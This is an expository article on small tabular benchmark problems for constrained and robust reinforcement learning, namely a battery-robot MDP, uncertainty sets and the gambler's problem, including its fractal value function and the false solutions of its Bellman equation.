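# Small tabular test problems for safe and robust reinforcement learning: the gambler's problem, chain walks and Frozen Lake

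## Constraints, uncertain models and exact answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. When the agent controls something that matters, reward is seldom the only concern. A delivery drone should be quick, for example, but it must also get home before its battery dies. Safe reinforcement learning, for the problems discussed here, means maximising reward under such constraints. Engineers also train these agents mostly in simulators, which never match the real machine exactly. Robust reinforcement learning seeks policies that keep working when the environment differs from the training model.

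Researchers who propose methods of either sort often test them first on very small problems. The three most common are a gambler betting on a biased coin, a walk along a chain of positions with some chance of slipping, and a slippery grid with holes in it. All three are tabular, meaning they have so few states and actions that a computer can store every quantity in a table and compute the exact answer. To follow the experiments, a reader needs the definitions of the ordinary, constrained and robust decision processes. A robot with a two-level battery is enough to illustrate all three.

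### A robot with two battery levels

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice that consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability p(s′|s,a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the idea with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. In a simplified version, when the battery is high, the robot can search for cans or wait for people to bring them. Searching earns 3 and leaves the battery high with probability 0.75 and low with probability 0.25. Waiting earns 2 and always leaves the battery high. When the battery is low, the robot can only recharge, which earns nothing and always returns the battery to high.

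A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The robot has a real choice only when its battery is high, so its policy can be described by one number, the probability of searching. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards from that state, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Here γ = 0.8, so a reward of 3 earned one step from now counts as 2.4.

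The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of wherever that action leads. For the robot this gives

V(high) = max { 3 + 0.8 × [0.75 V(high) + 0.25 V(low)], 2 + 0.8 V(high) }

V(low) = 0.8 V(high)

Value iteration solves these equations by repetition. It starts with the guess that both values are 0, puts the guess into the right-hand side, and takes the result as the new guess. The first sweep gives V(high) = 3, since searching earns 3 and waiting earns 2, and V(low) = 0. In the second sweep, searching gives 3 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 3 = 4.8 and waiting gives 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4, so V(high) = 4.8 and V(low) = 2.4. The third sweep gives 6.36 and 3.84. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most 0.8, so 32 sweeps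 are guaranteed to bring both values within 0.01 of the exact answer. The values converge to V(high) = 12.5 and V(low) = 10, and the best policy always searches. A robot that always waits has a value of 10 from the high state.

### A constraint that changes the answer

A constrained MDP adds a second signal, the utility, and a threshold d. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as maximising the reward value subject to the utility value being at least d. Some papers instead use a cost that must stay below a limit, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

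Suppose the office also wants the robot to be free for errands, which it can run only on a high battery. The robot starts with a high battery and gets a utility of 1 for each step that begins with the battery high and 0 for every other step. Always waiting then has a utility value of 5, the maximum, and always searching has about 4.17. With a threshold of 4, always searching, the reward-maximising policy, already satisfies the constraint, so the problem wouldn't test how a method handles constraints. With a threshold of 4.5, the constraint is binding because that policy violates it.

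Of the two deterministic policies, only "always wait" is left, with a reward value of 10. A robot that searches with probability 5/9 whenever its battery is high has a utility value of exactly 4.5 and a reward value of 11.5, which is 1.5 more than the best remaining deterministic rule based on the battery level alone. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through another two-state problem, in which allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much value as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. However, little randomising is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would, so with a single constraint it is enough to randomise in at most one state.

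The number 5/9 comes from a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. The trick is to stop treating the policy as the unknown. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. Reward value and utility value are both weighted sums of these counts. The counts must also balance, because every visit to a state is either the start or the result of an earlier move, and that condition is linear too. For the robot:

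maximise 3 x(search) + 2 x(wait), subject to

- x(search) + x(wait) = 1 + 0.8 × [0.75 x(search) + x(wait) + x(recharge)]
- x(recharge) = 0.8 × 0.25 x(search)
- x(search) + x(wait) ≥ 4.5
- no count below zero

The solution is 2.5 searches, 2 waits and 0.5 recharges. Dividing the 2.5 searches by the 4.5 choices made on a high battery gives a search probability of 5/9. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on constrained MDPs is the standard reference for this method. Ordinary software can solve such programs with thousands of states exactly, up to rounding.

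Adding a weighted utility to the reward turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but maximising that sum is not enough to find the constrained optimum. In the robot example, with a weight of 3 per unit of utility, always searching scores 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 and always waiting scores 10 + 15 = 25, as does every mixture of the two, so even the correct weight does not single out 5/9. With any lower weight the best policy always searches and breaks the constraint, while with any higher weight it always waits and gives up 1.5 of reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that the constrained optimum is one of the maximisers at the right weight, usually one among infinitely many. This matters for testing because primal-dual methods, the most common family of learning methods, adjust such a weight during training, and a learner that always follows the best policy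 for the current weight will jump between always searching and always waiting.

The threshold applies to an expected sum, so it does not constrain any single run. A robot that tosses one coin at the outset, then searches for ever with probability 0.6 and waits for ever otherwise, also scores 11.5 and 4.5, although in three runs out of five it follows a policy that would fail the constraint on its own. No policy that starts from a low battery gets a utility value above 4, so the same threshold cannot be met from there. The blog post mentions accountability and explainability as reasons to want a deterministic policy, since both suffer if what a customer sees or what a car does is decided at random. However, checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the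 problem.

### When the transition probabilities are wrong

So far, the probability that a search drains the battery has been exactly 0.25. In practice, this probability is an estimate from data or a setting in a simulator, and it may be wrong. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the observation that the optimal policy can be very sensitive to such errors. They worked out the standard remedy at about the same time as Iyengar (2002) did in *Robust dynamic programming*, which later papers usually cite in its journal version, Iyengar (2005).

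The remedy is the robust MDP. It replaces the single nominal model, the one the designer believes or trains on, with an uncertainty set of models around it. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst-case model, the member of the set that gives the policy its lowest value, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest robust value. Taken at face value this is a hard problem, since the set may contain infinitely many complete models. One assumption makes it easy. The uncertainty set is rectangular if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, so that a bad draw in one place does not restrict the draws elsewhere. The Bellman equation then survives with a single change:

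V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ × min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here P(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. The update replaces the expected next value with the lowest expected next value over that set. Repeating the update is called robust value iteration, and Iyengar proved that it converges at the same rate γ as ordinary value iteration.

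If the chance that searching drains the battery can be anything up to 0.75, while waiting and recharging remain certain, the worst case is always 0.75, because a low battery is worth less than a high one. The first sweep again gives values of 3 for a high battery and 0 for a low one. In the second, searching is worth 3 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 3 = 3.6 and waiting is worth 4.4, so the preferred action changes to waiting. The values settle at 10 and 8 under a policy of always waiting, while always searching has a robust value of 9.375. Always waiting is therefore better by 0.625 in the worst case, but worse by 2.5 if the nominal model is correct.

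Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the problem. Iyengar measured both the loss and the gain on randomly generated stopping problems with 100 and 200 states, in which the only decision is when to quit. With uncertainty sets wide enough to cover the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the robust policies did about 15% worse than the ordinary policies on the nominal model, but their worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. The two kinds of policy differed in only a few states. The trade-off is much poorer for the robot because the worst that can happen is an extra trip home.

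Under rectangularity, a robust problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, while a constrained problem may not. But linear programming does not carry over to the robust problem. Iyengar found that the natural robust version of the program is not convex, so the usual guarantees of finding the optimum no longer hold. A method that must handle both constraints and model uncertainty cannot fully rely on either deterministic policies or linear programming, as *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) discusses.

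Rectangularity has a drawback of its own, which Iyengar illustrates with an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first tells the player whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third. But a rectangular set allows one proportion of blue balls for the first announcement and a different one for the second, as if there were two urns. If the proportion is completely unknown, the modelled chance of red then ranges from one ninth to 1. The same can happen with the robot if a single ageing battery causes both the drain while searching and a failure to recharge. A rectangular set treats the two as unrelated and may combine them in a way that no real battery would.

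Rectangularity also lets the model change every time the robot returns to a state, whereas a real battery presumably has one fixed, unknown drain rate. This mismatch is harmless in most tests. Iyengar proved that, for a policy that does not change over time, a changing model and a fixed one give the same worst-case value. The worst case is then one fixed table of probabilities, which a tester can write down and simulate.

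### Three distances and the outcomes they allow

The designer still has to specify which models belong in the set, usually by picking a measure of distance from the nominal model and a radius, the largest distance allowed. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study the three measures that recur in the tabular experiments. Here p° is the nominal distribution over next states and p is an alternative. The third column gives the size of one error, in which a search drains the battery with probability 0.75 instead of the nominal 0.25.

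| Distance | Formula | Size of the error | Can it admit an outcome that p° rules out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p(s′) − p°(s′)\| | 0.50 | Yes |
| Chi-square | Σ (p(s′) − p°(s′))² / p°(s′) | 1.33 | No |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Σ p(s′) log [p(s′) / p°(s′)] | 0.55 | No |

The third column shows that a radius of 0.5 allows quite different amounts of uncertainty under each measure, so an experiment that gives all three sets the same radius does not compare them at equal uncertainty. Iyengar notes that the chi-square distance is never smaller than the KL distance, so at equal radius the chi-square set always lies inside the KL set.

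The last column matters more for small problems, and it follows from the formulas. If the nominal model gives a next state zero probability and another model gives it a positive probability, the chi-square and KL formulas divide by zero and the distance is infinite. No finite radius can include that other model, so these two sets can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already allows. For KL, the worst case multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the value of the outcome rises, then rescales so that the total is 1, which leaves any zero probability at zero. Total variation does not divide by the nominal probability, so it can move probability to any state in the table.

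Most small test problems contain moves with certain outcomes, and the robot has two, waiting and recharging. Under a chi-square or KL set wide enough to let the drain rate of searching reach 0.75, those two outcomes stay certain, and the robust policy waits, as worked out above. A total variation set of radius 0.5 also lets the drain rate reach 0.75, but it allows the battery to run down during half of all waits and half of all recharges to fail. The robust value of always waiting then falls to 6, below the 7.5 of always searching, so the robust policy searches even though the worst case for searching is the same. On the gambler's problem, a total variation set can likewise allow a bet to leave the gambler with an amount of money that neither side of the coin could produce.

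KL distance is not symmetric, so whether the restriction holds depends on the order of its arguments. Nilim and El Ghaoui use both orders in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. If the alternative model comes first, as in the table, it cannot give positive probability to an outcome that never occurred in the data. If the observed frequencies come first, which is the natural order for statistical confidence regions, such an outcome adds nothing to the sum, so the set can include models that allow it. Two "KL uncertainty sets" in different papers may therefore cover different kinds of model error.

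### Why test where the answer is known

Experiments on toy robots are justified only because these quantities are not available for real robots. The difference is clearest in what a tester can claim after an experiment.

The best possible score on the unconstrained robot problem is known to be 12.5, so if a learning algorithm earns 11.9, the tester knows that it fell short by 0.6. On a simulated walking robot, the best possible score is unknown, so the tester can only say that one algorithm beat another, and both may be poor.

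The worst case is harder still to measure by experiment. In large problems, researchers usually run the trained policy in several altered simulators and report the lowest score. Any error in that score is optimistic, because the true worst case may lie in a model that nobody tried. In a table, the recursion of Nilim and El Ghaoui gives the worst-case value of any fixed policy, whichever algorithm produced it. The method of Sun and colleagues can likewise find the worst-case model accurately in a table, but for large state spaces it must describe that model with adjustable parameters and learn it approximately. Computing time is only a minor objection at this scale. In Iyengar's timings on 500 states, robust value iteration needed as many sweeps as ordinary value iteration and took a little under twice as long. At 2,000 states it took almost five times as long, but the test problems are usually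 far smaller.

The benefit of exact answers is clearest for constraints. Suppose a learner settles on searching with probability 0.6 instead of 5/9. A short calculation proves that its utility value is then 4.464, below the required 4.5. With simulation alone, it would take about 500 runs for the shortfall to reach two standard errors. In a large problem, where many runs are impractical and the constraint often concerns rare events, a report that the constraint is satisfied may mean little more than that the sample was too small to reveal a violation.

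Exact answers also let a tester distinguish errors of principle from errors of estimation. An error of estimation comes from limited data, while an error of principle would remain even with unlimited data and computing time, because the method's target is the wrong policy. The algorithm of Panaganti and Kalathil draws a fixed number of samples for every state and action, estimates the nominal model from them, and then runs robust value iteration on the estimate. Running the same iteration on the true nominal model removes the estimation error, so any gap between the two results is due to limited data. The gap could be large. Their bound on the number of samples for a total variation set grows with the square of the number of states, whereas the best bound for ordinary reinforcement learning grows linearly. For KL the bound carries an extra factor of exp(1/(1−γ)), which is about 150 at the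 robot's discount factor and more than 10⁴³ at a discount factor of 0.99. These bounds cover the worst possible problem and may be far too pessimistic for any given one, which a tester can easily check on a problem with a known answer.

More samples do not fix errors of principle, such as a poorly chosen uncertainty set. Suppose the real battery runs down during half of all waits, which never happens in the simulator, and searching behaves just as the simulator predicts. Exact robust value iteration with the KL set described earlier still selects waiting, for a real value of about 7.1, when searching would have earned 12.5. The calculations are correct, but the designer chose a set that could not contain this failure, and further samples from the same simulator would only appear to support that choice.

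## The gambler's problem solved exactly

A gambler bets on a biased coin, trying to raise her capital to a fixed target. Before each flip she chooses a stake. A win adds the stake to her capital, a loss subtracts it, and she stops when she reaches the target or has nothing left. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), uses this problem as an example of value iteration in its chapter *Dynamic Programming*. There the target is $100, stakes are whole dollars, and the coin wins with probability 0.4. The gambler may not stake more than she has or more than she needs to reach the target.

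As an MDP, the problem has one state for each capital from $1 to $99, and the actions are the permitted stakes. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the probability of reaching the target from it.

### The chance of winning with unit bets

The gambler's problem grew out of an older one, gambler's ruin, in which every stake is one unit and the player makes no decisions. Blaise Pascal posed gambler's ruin to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published a version the following year.

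Let p be the chance of winning a bet, q = 1 − p the chance of losing it, N the target, and f(i) the chance of reaching N from a capital of i. After one bet the gambler has either i + 1 or i − 1, so

f(i) = p f(i+1) + q f(i−1)

with f(0) = 0 and f(N) = 1. Because p + q = 1, this rearranges to

f(i+1) − f(i) = (q/p) × [f(i) − f(i−1)]

Each extra unit of capital adds q/p times as much to the chance of winning as the unit before it. The sum of i such steps is a geometric series, and the condition f(N) = 1 sets its scale:

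f(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

With a fair coin every unit adds the same amount, and f(i) = i/N.

A gambler who starts halfway to the target wins with probability 1 / (1 + (q/p)^(N/2)), so a small advantage on each bet compounds quickly. In Huygens's version, two players start with 12 points each and roll three dice. The first player takes a point from the second on an 11 and gives one up on a 14, until one player has all 24. The odds of an 11 against a 14 are 9 to 5, so p is 9/14, and the formula gives the first player a 99.9% chance of winning.

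### Why the best stake reverses at one half

Once the gambler can choose her stakes, the simplest alternative to unit bets is a larger constant stake. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, points out that betting 2 units at a time from 2x towards 2a is the same game as betting 1 unit at a time from x towards a. The ruin formula therefore covers every constant stake that divides both the capital and the target. For a gambler with 8 units and a target of 16, it gives these chances of winning:

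| Stake on every bet | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.378 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 50% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 50% | 27.0% |
| 8 (a single bet) | 60.0% | 50% | 37.8% |

A larger stake lowers the chance of winning with the favourable coin, raises it with the unfavourable coin and makes no difference with a fair coin. These differences are greater in a larger table. In the textbook's version, a gambler with $50 wins 40% of the time by betting it all at once, but only about once in 640 million attempts with $1 bets.

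The reason is that each bet changes the gambler's expected capital by (2p − 1) times the stake. At the end she has either N or nothing, so her expected final capital is N times her chance of winning. Putting the two together gives

chance of winning = i/N + (2p − 1) × (expected total of all stakes) / N

If p is above 1/2, the gambler gains on average from each unit she stakes, so she should stake as much in total as she can before the game ends. Small bets allow this by making the game longer. At p = 0.6, starting from 8 units, she stakes an average of 37 units in total with unit bets, against 8 with the single bet. If p is below 1/2, she loses on average on each unit staked, so she should finish quickly. At p = 0.378, she stakes an average of 31.6 units in total with unit bets, which is enough to reduce her chance of success from one half to 1.8%.

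Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, shows that to prove a policy optimal, it is enough to check that staking a different amount once and then returning to the policy never raises the chance of winning.

For unit bets the check is short. Let r = q/p. Under unit betting the chance of winning from capital x depends on x only through r^x, and a single bet of y units changes the expected value of that quantity from r^x to r^x × h(y), where

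h(y) = p r^y + q r^(−y)

This function equals 1 at y = 0 and y = 1 and curves upwards, so it is above 1 for every stake of 2 or more. If p is above 1/2, then r is below 1 and a higher expected r^x means a lower chance of winning, so unit bets are optimal. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* credits this result to Ross. If p is below 1/2, a higher expected r^x means a higher chance of winning, so even one larger bet improves on unit betting.

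If the casino has no minimum bet and the coin is favourable, a half-unit bet beats a unit bet and a quarter-unit bet beats both, because the same curve, h, lies below 1 between 0 and 1. The chance of winning approaches 1 as the stakes shrink but never reaches it, so no optimal policy exists. A test with a favourable coin therefore has a well-defined answer only because stakes come in whole units.

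It remains to show that with an unfavourable coin the maximum stake is best, and this is harder. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved it in their 1965 book on gambling, which Siegrist follows. Measure capital as a fraction s of the target, and let F(s) be the chance of winning when the gambler always stakes the maximum, which is the smaller of s and 1 − s. Below one half she bets everything and must double her capital to survive. From one half upwards, a win ends the game and a loss leaves her with 2s − 1. So

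F(s) = p F(2s) for s up to 1/2

F(s) = p + q F(2s − 1) for s from 1/2 upwards

If she departs from this policy at capital s, her bet takes her to one of two capitals equally far below and above s. The proof must show that F(s) is at least q times F at the lower capital plus p times F at the higher one. Doubling the capitals reduces each comparison to one between numbers with fewer binary digits, and repeating this eventually leaves only 0 and 1. In some cases the doubling leaves an extra term, a non-negative number times q − p. This term is never negative for an unfavourable coin, so the inequality still holds.

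Stakes below the maximum can also be optimal. With 6 units and a target of 16, the gambler can stake all 6, or she can stake 2, which takes her to 8 or 4, and play the maximum from there. Both give a winning probability of p² + p²q, or 25.6% at p = 0.4. Sutton and Barto print a policy that stakes all $50 at a capital of $50 but only $1 at $51, and ask the reader to explain it. At $51, a $1 bet leaves at least $50 for the all-or-nothing flip, while a $49 bet wins at once if it succeeds but leaves $2 if it fails. The chance of winning is 40.3% either way. Siegrist constructs an infinite sequence of such alternatives for the version with unrestricted stakes. A test therefore needs to check the learned policy's value, because comparing its stakes one by one with the printed policy would count equally good choices as errors.

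The rule also depends on the gambler being free to make large bets. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, study a casino that caps each stake. If the cap is the target divided by a whole number, such as a half, a third or a quarter of the target, the gambler should still bet as much as she can. With a cap of 30% of the target, that policy need not be optimal.

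### The worst coin in an uncertainty set

Now suppose that the designer believes p to be 0.6 but wants a policy that holds up for every p in some range around it. For the moment, the uncertainty set can only reweight winning and losing, so the bet still ends in one of its two normal outcomes. The robust Bellman equation is then

V(s) = max over stakes a of min over allowed p of [ p V(s+a) + (1−p) V(s−a) ]

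V never decreases as capital grows, so V(s+a) is at least V(s−a), and the minimum is at the lowest allowed p for every stake. The robust value therefore equals the ordinary optimal value at that p. No policy can do better in the worst case, because the coin with the lowest p is one of the allowed models. The optimal policy for that coin attains this value, since it wins more often with any other allowed coin.

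This shortcut applies to the optimal robust value but can fail for a particular policy, such as one from a half-trained learner. Suppose the target is 16 and a policy stakes 2 units at a capital of 10, everything at 8, and nothing at 12, so that its capital stays at 12 for ever. From 10 it reaches the target only by losing the first bet and winning the second, which has probability p(1−p). That is 24% at p = 0.6 and 25% at p = 0.5, so the policy does worse with the more favourable coin. *How reactive gambling can backfire* (2025) analyses another betting scheme under which ruin becomes more likely as the chance of winning each round rises. Evaluating a given policy robustly therefore requires the full worst-case recursion.

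For the optimal policy, all that matters is whether the lowest allowed p is above or below 1/2. The formulas for the three distances, applied to a coin with a nominal p of 0.6, give the radius at which the lowest p reaches 1/2:

| Distance | Radius at which the lowest p is 1/2 | Lowest p at a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Chi-square | 0.042 | 0.445 |
| KL | 0.020 | 0.378 |

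Below the critical radius, the robust and ordinary policies both bet one unit at a time, so an experiment cannot distinguish a robust method from one that ignores uncertainty. Above it, the robust policy is to stake the maximum. If all three radii are 0.1, one uncertainty set just reaches the critical point and the other two extend well past it.

The last entry in the table, 0.378, comes from the earlier example. For a gambler with 8 units out of 16, the robust policy at a KL radius of 0.1 makes one maximum bet instead of unit bets. This raises her worst-case chance of winning from 1.8% to 37.8% and lowers her chance under the nominal coin from 96.2% to 60%. The gain and the loss are both about 36 percentage points, so the robust policy is attractive only to someone who thinks the worst-case coin is a real possibility.

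The trade-off is much worse right at the critical radius. At p = 0.49, the maximum bet wins 49% of the time and unit bets win 42%, so just beyond the threshold the protection adds at most a few points to the worst-case win probability, but lowers the win probability by 36 points if the nominal coin is correct. The robust value is continuous at the threshold because all stakes are equally good at p = 1/2, but the policy and its performance under the nominal model change abruptly.

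These results change if the uncertainty set can do more than reweight the coin. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) test a learning algorithm on the gambler's problem in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and define their total variation set over all states in the table. The worst case then moves probability from winning to a capital of zero, so a bet of any size carries a small chance of immediate ruin, and a long series of small bets runs that risk many times. Starting from 8 units with a target of 16 and a nominal p of 0.6, a radius of only 0.014 lowers the worst-case chance of reaching the target with unit bets to that of a single maximum bet, just under 59%. At the same radius, constant stakes of 2 units succeed 68% of the time in the worst case and stakes of 4 succeed 65% of the time, so neither extreme is best. The reversal at a radius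 of 0.1 occurs because the restricted set can only reweight the coin, and it will not appear in an experiment that uses the full set.

With the restricted set, or with a chi-square or KL set, which can only reweight existing outcomes, the lowest allowed chance of winning summarises all the uncertainty in the gambler's problem. The best policy reverses when this chance crosses 1/2, so the problem is a sensitive check that a method responds to the radius at all. It is a poor check of anything subtler, because the worst coin is the same for every capital and every stake. Rectangularity therefore does not make the solution more conservative, and a program that solved the ordinary problem with a pessimistic coin would get everything right. The problem cannot show whether a method handles worst cases that differ from one state to another.

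### The value function for an unfavourable coin

The shape of the value function also changes when p crosses 1/2. It is the smooth curve of the ruin formula for a favourable coin and unit bets, but for an unfavourable coin, Sutton and Barto's plot shows a jagged line with bumps that repeat at several scales. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) derived this jagged function exactly in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*. They use p for the chance of losing, so the formulas below exchange the letters to keep p as the chance of winning.

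Measure capital again as a fraction s of the target, and let the gambler stake any fraction she likes. Start from v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. At one half she bets everything, so

v(1/2) = q v(0) + p v(1) = p

At one quarter the bet takes her to 0 or 1/2, and at three quarters to 1/2 or 1:

v(1/4) = q v(0) + p v(1/2) = p²

v(3/4) = q v(1/2) + p v(1) = p + pq

The same step then fills in the eighths, the sixteenths and so on. Each new point lies midway between two old ones and takes a weighted average of their values, with weight q on the left neighbour and p on the right. At p = 0.4 the first three rounds give:

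| Capital s | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(s) | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.400 | 0.496 | 0.640 | 0.784 |

For a general s, write the capital in binary as 0.b₁b₂b₃… and let γ be the discount factor, which is 1 in the original problem. Then

v(s) = Σ over i of p γ^i bᵢ × (w₁ × w₂ × … × wᵢ₋₁)

where wⱼ is p if the digit bⱼ is 0 and q if it is 1. The i-th term is the discounted chance of reaching the target on exactly the i-th bet. As long as the leading digit of her capital is 0, the gambler has less than half the target and must win to stay in the game. When it is 1, a win finishes the game and only a loss prolongs it. For 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary, she wins at once with probability p, or loses and then wins twice, which adds qp². Wang and colleagues also prove that the whole-number problem has the same values. The textbook's plot therefore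 consists of exact samples of v at 0.01, 0.02 and so on.

The construction makes the function self-similar. Between 0 and 1/2, the graph is a copy of the whole graph with half the width and p times the height. Between 1/2 and 1, it is another copy with half the width and q times the height, raised to start where the first ends. Each copy contains two smaller copies, and so on without end.

Without discounting, v is continuous and strictly increasing, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere, that is, everywhere except on a set of total length zero. *Random* explains this by treating an endless sequence of coin flips as a binary number between 0 and 1, with a 0 for each win and a 1 for each loss. The gambler wins exactly when this random number is smaller than her starting capital, so v(s) is the probability that it falls below s. With p = 0.4, 60% of its digits are ones in the long run, but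 almost every number between 0 and 1 has 50% ones. The random number therefore lands, with probability 1, in a set of total length zero, and the entire rise of v from 0 to 1 takes place on that set.

Even in the $100 version, the step from $49 to $50 raises the chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, because a gambler with $50 can reach the goal in one flip. The step from $50 to $51 raises it by only 0.3 points. At finer and finer scales, the slope just to the left of one half grows without limit, and the slope just to the right shrinks to zero. The same happens at every quarter, eighth and sixteenth.

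Discounting makes the function even rougher by adding jumps at all these points. With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, a gambler with exactly half the target has a value of 0.36. If she has slightly less than half, she cannot reach the target in one bet, and her value is about 0.28.

### What this means for neural networks

Most practical methods cannot store a value for every state, so they fit a simpler function to the values. Wang and colleagues prove limits on how accurate this fit can be for the gambler's problem. If the fitted function is constant on each of N equal intervals, its average error is at least of the order of 1/N. If its slope never exceeds some limit L, as is true of a neural network with given weights, the average error is at least a constant divided by L. They conclude that a neural network cannot represent the optimal value function exactly.

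That conclusion is correct but matters little in practice. For the undiscounted problem, the paper's argument can be used to calculate the error of the best step function, which is pq/N when N is a power of 2. At p = 0.4 the error is 0.24/N, compared with 0.25/N for a straight line, so by this measure the fractal value function is slightly easier to approximate than a straight line.

The bound for functions of limited slope comes entirely from the jump at one half, so it is zero without discounting, when v has no jump. No function of limited slope can match the undiscounted v exactly, because v is infinitely steep in places. But v is continuous, and neural networks can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired. A network's slope limit depends on its weights, so training can raise it.

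A network with 16 hidden units can represent the function that connects the exact values at the sixteenths of the target with straight lines. At p = 0.4, this function approximates the exact value function with an average error of 0.1/16, or about 0.6 percentage points, and a largest error of 1.8 points. A learning algorithm might not find those weights, but this function's shape does not prevent it.

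Some algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated value with respect to the action. In the gambler's problem, the true slope is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the remaining points that matter, so it gives no useful direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may therefore behave unpredictably. However, the algorithms use the slope of a fitted network, which reflects the average rise over some distance and can still be informative. The paper has no experiment that shows how much of the difficulty remains.

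### False solutions of the Bellman equation

With a discount factor below 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, the optimal value function. Wang and colleagues prove that without discounting, the equation for the continuous problem with an unfavourable coin also has other solutions, in which every capital strictly between 0 and the target has the same value C, where C can be any number from 1 upwards.

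Such a function satisfies the equation because the gambler can always make a bet so small that she neither wins nor goes broke on that flip. Both outcomes are then worth C, and so is their average, and no larger bet does better. If C is 1, the function assigns a winning probability of 1 to any starting capital. With these small bets, each state's value is computed from other states with the same value, and because there is no discounting, the equation holds even if she never reaches the target.

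In the tabular version, the equation has only the correct solution if every stake must be at least one unit, because a gambler with a single unit has to risk it. But Sutton and Barto allow a stake of zero, which leaves the gambler's capital and its value unchanged, so the constant solutions satisfy the equation again. Value iteration that starts from zero still rises to the correct values. If it starts with a value of 1 in every state, it stops immediately and returns those values, which wrongly imply that the gambler is certain to win.

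Q-learning, the best-known method for learning values from experience, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the current pair towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Wang and colleagues argue that without discounting, Q-learning may converge to a large constant, which is also easier to fit than a fractal.

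Allowing a stake of zero is one way this could begin. Staking nothing leads back to the same state, so Q-learning moves the zero stake's estimate towards the highest estimate in that state, which is never lower than the zero stake's own. The zero stake's estimate can therefore rise but not fall. Whenever a lucky run pushes the estimate for another stake too high, part of the error passes to the zero stake and stays there. Implementations should prevent this by requiring a stake of at least one unit.

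Discounting also removes the false solutions, but it changes the objective. Staking the maximum remains optimal at every discount factor if the coin is unfavourable, but if the coin is favourable, discounting penalises unit bets because they take a long time. Starting with 8 units and a goal of 16, at p = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, unit bets have a discounted value of 0.505, a single maximum bet 0.588, and constant stakes of 2 units 0.649. The switch from maximum to unit stakes at exactly p = 1/2 therefore holds only without discounting. An experimenter who adds a discount factor for convenience may find large stakes on a favourable coin and attribute them to robustness when they result from discounting.

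### How far the wider claims follow

Wang and colleagues present the function as a complexity previously unexplored in reinforcement learning, and they doubt that researchers can generally assume value functions are smooth. Probability theorists already knew the function. Siegrist derives it, and its zero slope almost everywhere, from the work of Dubins and Savage. The blog Computational Complexity (2012) discussed the same recurrence and property eight years before Wang and colleagues. Their paper contributed the formula with discounting, the full set of Bellman solutions, and the connection to learning algorithms.

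The gambler's problem has simple rules and a single reward, but its value function is not smooth on any interval, so simplicity does not guarantee smoothness. As evidence that this happens in other problems, Wang and colleagues offer only a similar-looking plot from Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. Mitrea and Sterk (2025) give some further support. They repeatedly apply one of two functions, chosen at random each time, and study the probability that the result goes to plus infinity rather than minus infinity. Under certain conditions, this probability is a self-similar function of the starting point and has zero slope almost everywhere, so the gambler's problem is not an isolated case. But their setting is also one-dimensional and has only two possible outcomes per step.

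This roughness may cause less trouble in physical control, because the gambler's fractal depends on bets that pay out exactly. A small, continuously distributed random error in every payout would average the value over neighbouring capitals and remove the infinite slopes. Most real machines have noise of that kind, though a deterministic simulator may not. Even within the gambler's problem, the roughness disappears when the coin is favourable and the gambler makes unit bets.

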